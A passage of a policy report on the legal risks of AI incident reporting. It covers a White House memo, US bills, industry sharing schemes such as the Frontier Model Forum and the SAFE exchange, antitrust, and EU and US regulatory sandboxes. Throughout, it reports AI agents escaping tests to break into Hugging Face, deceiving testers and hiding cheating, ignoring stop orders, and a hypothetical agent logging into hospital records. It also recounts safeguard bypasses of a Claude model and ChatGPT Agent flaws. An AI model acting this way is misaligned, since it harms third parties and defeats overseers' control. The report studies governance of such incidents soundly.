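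The standards were for developers whose models might cause an incident, while the relief from legal fears was for companies that might suffer one. The developers arguably needed encouragement more. Constantin noted that they had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

The relief may have been broader than that. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that officials at the meeting advised agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, for at least the next 12 months. The officials reportedly thought that existing enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing. Emergent is a software vendor that relied on one unnamed official and got the meeting's date wrong, so this is weak evidence. But the policy it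 describes closely resembles what the White House ordered three weeks later.

On 7 December the White House sent agencies a memo on cyber threats. The memo, as quoted by Geller, requires them to "immediately review" their policies and legal powers on cybersecurity incidents and take lawful steps to encourage voluntary sharing. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reported in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* that agencies should propose ways to reduce liability from reporting incidents, including those that companies are not legally required to disclose. Companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report.

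The timing suggests the administration was preparing for Congress to let the 2015 information-sharing law expire on 11 December. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case that happens.

Accounts differ on what the 12 months in the memo mean. Stan and The News International describe a year in which agencies will encourage companies to report. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same Bloomberg story, describes a deadline of up to 12 months for agencies to put measures in place. If it is a deadline, some agencies may offer nothing until December 2027, and a company that reports to one of them before then would be relying on a policy that does not exist yet.

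It is also unclear how much the memo helps AI developers. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, addressed it to "the owners and operators of our nation's critical infrastructure and other sectors". Hugging Face clearly fits the memo's purpose because it was the victim of a cyberattack. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, would depend on agencies extending it the same leniency. Like the 2015 sharing law, the memo may not cover a model that only deceives its testers.

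The memo rewards voluntary reports, but the task force said in October that notifying the government is mandatory. An agency could therefore treat a developer's report as required and offer nothing in return. The administration could settle this by stating that a report counts as voluntary unless a named law required it.

### What can a memo waive?

A president can direct how agencies use the discretion the law gives them. An agency usually chooses which violations to pursue and what penalty to seek, so it can promise leniency to companies that report promptly and fix the problem. The Justice Department's Criminal Division already has a policy of declining to prosecute companies that disclose their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC jointly said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information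 was unlikely to breach competition law.

A president's order cannot override other laws. When an earlier president issued an order on cybersecurity, LexBlog pointed out that the executive branch had no legal authority to indemnify companies that met minimum security standards, or to exempt the information they shared from the Freedom of Information Act. Only Congress could do those things, and it created the exemption in the 2015 sharing law. If that law expires, the memo cannot restore the exemption. Agencies can still strengthen the existing exemption for confidential business information by assuring companies that they will keep reports private.

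Suppose the clinic's developer reports in March 2027 that its agent logged into a hospital's records, and every federal agency has adopted a generous policy. The FTC might decline to seek a penalty, and federal prosecutors might decline to bring charges. But the hospital and the patient could still sue, and their lawyers could demand the engineer's memo. California's attorney general could also sue, as Bonta did over the Hugging Face breach, and European authorities could act under their own law.

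The federal promise might not last either. Presidential memos normally state that they create no enforceable rights against the government. A company that relied on an agency's written policy could argue that punishing it would be unfair, but it might not win. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so an agency could pursue the developer over the hospital login until about 2032, under a different president and long after the 12 months ended. A careful agency would promise that any report made while its policy is in force stays protected after the policy ends.

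Federal leniency would still benefit a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, because the FTC has subpoenaed both, but a presidential memo cannot stop private lawsuits.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could stop them, but the main bills on advanced AI have other priorities. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

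These powers would make the government less dependent on a company's willingness to report. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could withhold approval from a company that hid its failures. The FAA has similar leverage over pilots. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a failed test on the day it happened. Someone would still have to decide what the evaluators could pass on and to whom.

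The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This would help Hugging Face considerably, because it would no longer have to fit an AI agent's behaviour into a law about human hackers. But a developer who reported that its model had entered someone's system would come close to admitting liability. The liability rule therefore strengthens the case for including use protection in the bill. It also gives the injured company a clearer right to compensation, so the company would depend less on the report to prove fault.

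None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A developer promised protection by a federal regulator could therefore still face state enforcement, unless Congress also set a rule for how states may use federal reports.

### Immunity in exchange for documentation

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025, but it did not become law. It would have given AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits over errors their products make while doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals are using them to serve clients. In return, developers would have had to publish how they designed the model to behave, what it is for, and its known limitations and ways of failing. They could have redacted trade secrets unrelated to safety if they explained why.

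The RISE Act would give a developer immunity over an incident because of what it had published beforehand, whereas a safe harbour for incident reports protects what a company says afterwards. Under the bill, the developer would not have to report the incident to anyone to keep its immunity.

Suppose a doctor at the clinic uses an AI tool to read scans, and the tool misses a tumour. If the developer had published a warning that the tool often misses small tumours, the patient could not sue the developer and would have to claim against the doctor, who relied on the tool despite the warning. If the developer knew about the weakness and left it out of the documentation, it would lose its immunity. With ordinary use protection for reports, the patient could sue the developer in both cases, but could not use a report about the missed tumour as evidence.

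The RISE Act would reward developers for disclosing flaws even when nobody has been harmed, which reporting laws neglect. Developers would have to update their documentation within 30 days of discovering a new way their product fails. This would reveal some flaws before they caused an incident, which SB 53 is not designed to do. The bill would not protect reckless or deliberate misconduct, even if the developer had published a warning.

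However, the patient makes a large sacrifice, giving up a claim against the company that made the tool in exchange for a document that the doctor may never have read. The exchange also works only where a professional is an intermediary between the AI system and the person it harms. Hugging Face was not a client of anyone using OpenAI's models, and no doctor or lawyer was supervising the agents that broke into its systems.

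## Can AI companies share failures among themselves?

AI companies can lawfully tell each other about most of their failures, and in March 2025 six of them agreed to share some of what they learn about dangerous flaws. In August 2026 a much larger group proposed an exchange for incidents involving AI agents. Neither arrangement protects a company from liability to people its system has harmed. Competition law usually allows rivals to share information about a safety flaw, but an agreement about when to release a model may be illegal.

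### Six developers and a private contract

The Frontier Model Forum has so far tried out its agreement among six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not on the list, and neither is any Chinese developer. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak (a way of getting past its safeguards)
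- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

These categories are broader than those in the 2015 sharing law and would probably let a developer tell the other five that its model had learned to cheat on its tests and hide the cheating.

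A member may use the information it receives for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, it may test its own models for the same weakness, prepare for a similar attack, or create training data to close a known safety gap. It may not use a rival's findings just to build a better product. This rule can be hard to enforce because a model that detects its own mistakes is both safer and easier to sell.

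The Forum says it designed the legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The limits on use help with both. But the contract gives members little protection against lawsuits from outsiders. If one member warns the others about a fault, a plaintiff can demand the warning from any of the six members, and a member that received it and did nothing will have proof in its own files that it knew about the fault.

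The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member companies and practical resources for dealing with misuse. It gives no figures, and outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the members exchanged, whether all six contributed or what anyone changed as a result.

The events of July 2026 are not encouraging. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching for what OpenAI had just announced publicly, although both companies had signed the agreement 16 months earlier. According to LASST's complaint, OpenAI had taken an affected tool offline on 5 July, so a private warning could have reached Anthropic about two weeks before the announcement. OpenAI may have sent a warning that neither company has mentioned, or it may have been too unsure of the facts to warn anyone.

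### The SAFE exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, which supports open-source software, is hosting the public consultation.

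Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The duty would apply even if the model or the company's staff believed that the target was a simulation. That clause fits the 2026 cases closely, since several began as tests.

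In the case of the clinic's AI agent, the hospital login would clearly count, but the deleted appointments might not, because the agent had permission to manage them. The developer could therefore have to report the login, which harmed nobody, but not the deletions that made a patient seriously ill.

The table applies the draft's deadlines to the hospital login. It assumes that the developer discovers the login on Thursday 4 March 2027 and that every period runs from discovery. The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the others come from Axios.

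| Deadline | What the developer must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the hospital | 4 March, ideally |
| 72 hours | Tell customers if there is a credible exposure of their data | 7 March |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report | 10 March |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | 3 April |
| 90 days | Report on its repairs | 2 June |

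The hospital would hear about the login before SAFE did. It could then change its passwords, but it would also know whom it could sue. The 30-day deadline is flexible, because security, legal and investigative constraints can all justify publishing less or later.

The draft would also require members to preserve detailed evidence, including the prompts the agent received, a trace of its steps, the tools it used, its permissions and credentials, and any point where a human approved an action. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools, works like an aircraft's flight recorder. With those records, outside experts could work out which safeguard failed.

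They would need that much detail because an agent's failure seldom resembles an ordinary software bug. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, points out that there may be "no patch to issue" when a model finds and uses access it should not have had. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since companies never publish cases in which an agent tested a boundary and failed to cross it (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

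Reports would go to SAFE itself. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Governments could attend as "non-controlling observers". In the CircleID article, Accascina objects that this arrangement has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports. Accascina would keep reports confidential but publish their lessons by default, and would not let the company whose system failed decide alone whether publication is safe.

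SAFE may also lack the members it most needs. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) noted that the coalition began in July without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent when the draft appeared. Amazon joined that day and Microsoft was also contributing, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, so at least two companies belong to both the alliance and the Forum. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

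### Can plaintiffs get the evidence?

AI companies can share failures among themselves, but the draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents for the web, concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer can also request the records a member preserves to help others learn. It expects companies to respond rationally by keeping quiet. In *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), TinyFish adds that SAFE offers companies no equivalent of the pilots' penalty waiver.

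The criticism is correct but applies unevenly. A company that expects a lawsuit in an American court must already preserve the relevant records, and a judge can punish it for deleting them. SAFE's evidence rule would therefore change little after a serious intrusion. It would matter more after a near miss, when nobody expects a lawsuit and the company could otherwise let its logs expire. Those logs could become very damaging to the company if the same fault hurt someone a year later.

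The report to SAFE would be a new document, and the company could hardly claim it was privileged after sending it to an industry body. A plaintiff could ask the company for it, or subpoena SAFE for every similar report it held. The 2015 sharing law would not keep the report out of a lawsuit over the intrusion.

Membership could even create a new legal risk. If a company advertises its membership and then misses the four-day deadline, the FTC could treat the advertisement as misleading.

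SAFE's backers have not offered a legal answer, and rely instead on the existing habit of sharing in cybersecurity. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people "want to share". That may be true of the people Soriano has met, but many of the alliance's members sell security products or chips, and are more likely to learn from a report than to have to write one about their own models. When a CircleID reader asked what SAFE could offer AI developers in place of immunity, Accascina, who did not write the draft, replied that it would at least provide a common record where none exists.

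### When can rivals compare notes?

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing without considering whether it had benefits, but they judge an exchange of information by its likely effects. They look at what the companies shared, how specific and recent it was, and how many competitors there are.

By that test, sharing safety findings is fairly easy to defend. Rivals learn nothing about a company's future prices from a new jailbreak, and customers benefit when those rivals fix the same weakness. Sharing release dates is much riskier. A company that knows its main rival will launch nothing before June can delay its own improvements or keep its prices up. Sharing test results for an unreleased model falls between the two, because it may warn others about a danger but also shows how far ahead the developer is. All such exchanges look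 more suspicious because there are few frontier developers, and a few companies can coordinate more easily than many.

A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. In 2014 the department cleared a proposal by CyberPoint, a security firm, for a platform where companies would share reports of cyberattacks. But general advice has been scarcer since December 2024, when the department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

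Under the 2015 sharing law, companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or reduce a cybersecurity threat. This exemption does not cover price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. It would end if Congress let the law expire.

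In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed a broader exemption for AI. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let companies exchange information in good faith about listed risks, including weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and models that evade human control. It would also let them agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first sent the Attorney General and the FTC written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

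| What rivals share or agree | Ordinary antitrust law | The 2015 exemption | Latta's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an intruder got in | Usually lawful | Covered | Covered if it relates to a listed risk |
| How a model deceived its testers | Usually lawful | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Dangerous abilities of an unreleased model | Depends on the detail and the purpose | Probably not covered | Covered if they relate to a listed risk |
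| Planned release dates | Risky | Excluded | Possibly covered, if exchanged only for safety |
| An agreement to delay a release | Very risky | Not covered | Covered after written notice |
| Prices | Very risky; fixing them is illegal | Excluded | Excluded |

As the fourth row shows, Latta's list of exclusions closely follows the 2015 law's but omits customer lists and future competitive plans. The omission makes sense for agreements to slow down, because a company could hardly discuss a delay without revealing its plans, but it also makes the amendment easier to abuse.

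Latta included several safeguards. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any use for another purpose was insubstantial. A company receiving information would need internal controls on how its staff used it. The exemption would not apply if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. That last safeguard protects the public but makes the exemption much less valuable, because a company sharing information could not be sure that the government would later find its conduct acceptable.

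The amendment had evidently not become law by October. AI companies were still asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration thought the companies wanted to keep out competitors, as the headline suggests.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already taken a similar view. On 15 September, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Reuters). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name a company, but Anthropic's chief executive had asked the week before for permission to coordinate a slower pace.

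Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down limits what customers can buy, and the companies that make it may profit. There is much less reason to suspect a company that tells its rivals how its model escaped from a test. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but still propose a way to structure safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow cooperation on safety, and it mostly can when companies share failures.

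However, FTC approval would not remove the risk, because customers can also sue for antitrust violations and recover three times their losses. One lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The suit is about the pace of development rather than sharing failures, but a cautious lawyer may still advise a company to avoid any meeting with those rivals. A US exemption also would not bind the European Commission, which enforces the EU's own ban on anticompetitive agreements.

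The clinic's developer has little to fear from antitrust law, because a small company does not restrain trade by warning others about a fault in appointment software. Its problem is the patient's lawsuit, and an antitrust exemption would not protect it from that.

### Government-backed hubs

Experts want better channels for sharing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked possible improvements to AI security. They placed information and incident sharing second in importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. The group was small and selected, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

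The US government has proposed one hub and built another. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, to share warnings about AI security threats across critical industries. Companies usually run their own ISACs, but the plan put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of this one and set no date for it to open. The department already runs the channel that the 2015 law protects, so it is well placed to handle warnings about attacks, but a developer might hesitate to tell the department about failures of its own model.

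A company would have more reason to hesitate before disclosing a failure under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security fine companies up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The bill would also require companies to report to the Secretary within 15 days of using their power to shut down a model or cut off users. The department would then both collect candid warnings and punish companies. Aviation avoided that combination by sending pilots' reports to NASA.

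The other hub, Gold Eagle, followed an executive order of June 2026. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its launch in July. AI developers and providers of essential services, such as hospitals and banks, would share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI and coordinate their responses to avoid duplicating work.

The government soon cut the project back. On 14 August CISA redefined it as a service that sorts vulnerability reports by urgency, merges duplicates, and then passes the reports to VINCE, an existing platform. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) lists doubts that commentators had raised: whether the Treasury had the authority to coordinate the project, whether the team behind VINCE could handle the volume of reports that AI would generate, and whether a single store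 of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. The smaller version addresses the doubt about the Treasury's authority better than the other two.

Even the original Gold Eagle would have missed most of what this kind of sharing needs to cover, because it deals with flaws that AI finds in other software. If a model discovers a security hole in a hospital's records system, that hole falls within Gold Eagle's scope. But if an agent uses the hole to log in without permission, the fault in the agent might never be reported there.

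### Hiding one company among six

Removing identifying details might make companies more willing to share reports with each other or with a hub. A trusted recipient can delete the company's and model's names, replace exact dates with a season, and combine several reports into one lesson. For example, "An agent used a software-download tool to reach the internet" would help most developers and reveal little about which company had the incident.

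The protection depends on how many companies could plausibly have sent the report. If it comes from one of the Forum's six members, an outsider guessing at random has a one in six chance of naming the right company. Another member can rule itself out, so its chance is one in five. A detail about the type of test may narrow the candidates to two. If a journalist asks all six companies and five deny sending the report, the journalist can infer that the sixth sent it, even if that company doesn't answer.

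Companies can hide the source by sharing only totals. Suppose the six want to know how many times their agents ignored an order to stop last quarter. The first company adds its own count, 3, to a large secret number, say 5,417, and passes on 5,420. Each of the others adds its count and passes on the result. When 5,427 comes back, the first company subtracts its secret number and announces the total, 10. No company can work out another's count unless the companies before and after that one secretly compare what they passed on. But an engineer would most want to know why the agents failed to stop, and that can't be learned from the total.

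Even a total can reveal one company's data when few companies contribute. American antitrust agencies once had a rule of thumb for healthcare price and cost surveys, and other industries adopted it. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic needed at least five contributors, none of whom supplied more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the rule in 2023, but it is still a useful way to judge how well a total conceals each contributor's data. Six frontier developers would narrowly meet the five-contributor minimum, but the group would fail the one-quarter limit if one developer accounted for four of the ten failures.

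Anonymity is easier for the thousands of businesses that build products on other companies' models. If the clinic's developer described the deleted appointments to a large exchange, few readers could guess the developer's name. The Linux Foundation wants SAFE to include businesses like these as well as model developers, which would make each report harder to trace if enough of them joined. But the clinic's developer could not hide the login from the hospital, because SAFE's rules would require it to tell the hospital first.

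## What do test beds and regulatory sandboxes protect?

Regulatory sandboxes mainly protect developers from fines while they test under a regulator's supervision. Other test beds can keep a developer's failures confidential, but they usually leave its legal duties unchanged. Neither can stop outsiders from suing when a system under test gets into their computers, because they never agreed to the rules.

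### Who finds out when a test fails?

Suppose the developer of the clinic's appointment agent had tested it in a test bed before selling it, and the agent had deleted a week of practice appointments. The kind of test bed would determine who learned of the fault and what they could do about it.

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator would learn of a fault by supervising the test. It could stop the test or tell the developer to fix the fault, and it might have promised beforehand not to fine the developer.

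A developer can also give government specialists access to its system under a testing agreement. In 2025, testers at NIST's AI centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day and later described them publicly. This arrangement worked well without relaxing any law, but the flaws had hurt nobody and OpenAI had little reason to hide them.

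The third possibility is a shared technical facility, where companies use common equipment, test scenarios and data. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), the EU supports four such facilities, for farming, healthcare, manufacturing and cities, with more than €220 million over five years. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* likens them to "operational sandboxes", which offer somewhere to test but no relief from the law. The facility's staff would probably see the deleted appointments, but other companies would hear about them only if the contract provided for it.

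| Arrangement | Who sees a failure? | What can they do with the knowledge? | What does the developer get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | The regulator | Require a fix, stop the test, revise its guidance | Relief from some penalties |
| Government testing agreement | Government testers, and any agency they may tell | Whatever the agreement and the law allow | Expert findings, usually without legal relief |
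| Shared technical facility | The facility's staff, and other members if the contract says so | Whatever the contract allows | Equipment, tools and contractual confidentiality |

### How an EU sandbox works

Articles 57 and 58 of the EU AI Act govern its sandboxes. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58* reproduce the text as amended in July 2026.

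A developer applies to a national authority, which must use fair and transparent criteria and decide within three months. Small companies take part for free, apart from exceptional costs. A developer can apply together with a customer, so the clinic could join too. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* describes a draft regulation that would require the AI system to be new to the market or undergoing substantial modification.

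The developer and the authority then agree a plan that sets out the aims, methods, conditions and duration of the test. The plan can include testing in real-world conditions if they agree specific safeguards.

During the test, the authority advises the developer on risks and how to comply with the law. The developer must reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that emerges. If the developer can't, the authority can suspend the test or end it permanently, and must tell the EU's AI Office.

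When a sandbox project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the developer did and what both sides learned. Other authorities must take the report "positively into account" when they check whether the product complies with the Act, which may speed up approval. The European Commission can read the report only if the developer agrees, and it can be published only if the developer and the authority both explicitly agree. Each authority must also publish an annual report covering incidents and lessons, or a summary of that report. In a small sandbox, readers may be able to guess which company an incident concerns.

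Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, a developer that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. The developer stays liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties.

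The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective ones, so a company that already sells a product and wants to test a modified version may not be protected from fines. It would be wise to ask the authority to confirm in writing that it is.

Neither article bars a plaintiff from using the exit report. The authority must not disclose confidential information, but a court may order the developer to hand over its own copy. If the report describes a known fault, it could harm the developer's case as much as the engineer's memo.

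### The clinic in a sandbox

Suppose the clinic is in the EU and the developer tests the agent there before putting it on the market. The plan requires a receptionist to approve every deletion. The receptionist approves a batch without noticing that it contains a week of appointments, and a patient misses a treatment and becomes seriously ill.

The developer kept to the plan, so the authority cannot fine it under the AI Act, but the patient can still sue. If the developer had switched off the approval step to finish the test sooner, it would have broken the plan and lost its protection from fines.

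If the agent also finds a password and logs into the hospital's records, the hospital can sue the developer regardless of what the plan said. The data protection authority can also fine the developer, unless the authority helped supervise the test and the developer followed its guidance.

The protection from fines may do little for a company testing appointment software, because such software probably falls outside the Act's high-risk category and is therefore subject to few duties. A company testing software that screens job applicants would benefit more.

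The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports a criticism that continuing liability may deter developers from joining. But developers that test outside a sandbox are liable too, so liability alone doesn't make joining worse than staying out. Joining does add a regulator who sees any failure and writes a report about it, and companies that fear lawsuits might reasonably object to that.

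### When the sandboxes open

The July amendments gave member states another year to open their sandboxes, until 2 August 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms the date. The rules for most high-risk systems, including recruitment software, apply from 2 December 2027, so a company that joins a sandbox opening on the 2 August deadline will have four months to prepare. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028.

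Spain had the only working sandbox under the Act in August 2025. Five other countries were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans, according to figures from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). The Regulatory Review still counted only one working sandbox in May 2026. The Future of Life Institute had listed Denmark's as operational a year earlier, but that sandbox began by giving advice on data protection, which may explain the different count.

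Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December, Spain's AI authority published guidelines on complying with the Act, drawing on its experience with the sandbox. The guidelines help companies prepare their products for market, which is different from explaining what failed in a test and why.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that authorities will use the sandboxes to help businesses with "new and complex legal questions" before a product goes on sale. A company has a good reason to approach a regulator with a legal question, but may not have a good reason to do so after an embarrassing failure.

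Countries may also compete to attract companies. Marcelin warns that developers could choose the least demanding sandbox, and Article 58 increases the incentive by requiring every member state to recognise participation in the others' sandboxes. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, names attracting developers as one of three main challenges, along with building the authorities' capacity and coordinating them. On 4 December 2026, member states agreed a non-binding recommendation with common principles for sandboxes in general. Under the recommendation, member states should set terms on liability, confidentiality and intellectual property, and have procedures for stopping harmful experiments, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

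### Why frontier developers may not need one

The AI Act mostly does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, so a developer that tests an unreleased model in a closed laboratory has few duties under the Act and little need for protection from its fines. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that this exclusion expressly does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that calling a product a "beta" makes no difference.

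An escape like the Hugging Face breach complicates this because the test leaves the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended to do that. A lawyer could therefore argue that an accidental escape is still laboratory research that went wrong. In that case, the company would not have faced the fines that a sandbox protects against, and the sandbox would not protect it from the victim's lawsuit.

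The amendments also let the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox, mainly for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. That could suit OpenAI or Anthropic better than a national sandbox, because the AI Office already supervises their models and would understand the technology. But it can also fine them, so they might prefer to discuss failures with someone else.

### Utah, Texas and a federal proposal

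American sandboxes differ more from one another because each state decides which of its rules to relax. Delaware approved one in 2025, according to IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025). Utah and Texas have broader schemes. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal one in the SANDBOX Act in September 2025.

| Scheme | What can it relax? | For how long? | What must participants report? |
|---|---|---|---|
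| Utah | State penalties, for example by allowing time to fix a violation or reducing a fine | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 months | Harm to consumers, privacy breaches and unauthorised use of data, immediately |
| Texas | State laws and regulations that the state agrees to waive | Up to 36 months, which the state can extend | Performance, risk reduction and feedback, every quarter |
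| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal regulations that agencies agree to waive or modify | Two years, renewable up to ten | Harm to health or safety, economic damage and deceptive practices, within 72 hours |

Utah negotiates terms with each company. One agreement, announced in January 2026, lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the company arranged malpractice insurance for the AI. The insurance matters more to an injured patient than the sandbox terms because it means somebody can pay compensation.

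The state office that runs the scheme also studied mental health chatbots, and its work contributed to a 2025 law that restricts their use of personal data and advertising. The law also applies to chatbots outside the scheme.

Utah requires companies in its scheme to report harm immediately, but a company can lose its place in the scheme because of what it reports. It then also loses its relief from penalties, when it is most likely to need it. The rule protects the public from bad products but discourages companies from reporting doubtful cases. Utah could make companies more willing to report by promising that any company that reports promptly will keep the agreed relief for the event it reported.

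In Texas, the attorney general cannot pursue a sandbox participant for breaking a waived law during the test, but the state cannot waive the core prohibitions in its AI law, such as the ban on developing AI to encourage self-harm. Outside the sandbox, the same law gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. This removes one reason for companies to avoid testing. However, a company can use the defence without telling anyone what it found, so other companies may learn nothing from the discovery.

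All three schemes deal with penalties that governments control. A Utah agreement would not bind Texas, and neither state can waive federal law. A frontier developer's agent might reach a server anywhere, so relief in one state covers very little of the developer's risk.

### Testing by the federal government

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave national security officials 60 days to find a way of identifying the most capable models and to arrange voluntary government testing of each one for 30 days before release. The order ruled out any mandatory licence. The deadline passed on 1 August without a publicly confirmed framework, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane.

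By then the government had shown how it might act on a finding. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's tests indicated that weaker models could also find vulnerabilities and write such code, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated.

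The department withdrew the order almost 20 days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for joint research. The executive order had called testing voluntary, but for Anthropic it had become a condition of doing business. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

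The finding came from Amazon, not from a government test, so the episode isn't evidence that officials punish companies for cooperating. But it does show that, even with a testing agreement, a developer that lets the government examine an unreleased model may be giving it grounds to block the release. If the model is dangerous, blocking it is the right result, and a promise never to act on test results would defeat the purpose of testing. A more sensible promise would cover procedure. The government could agree to tell the developer before acting, allow a short time to fix the problem unless the danger is immediate, and publish the standard it applies.

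### The UK's AI Airlock

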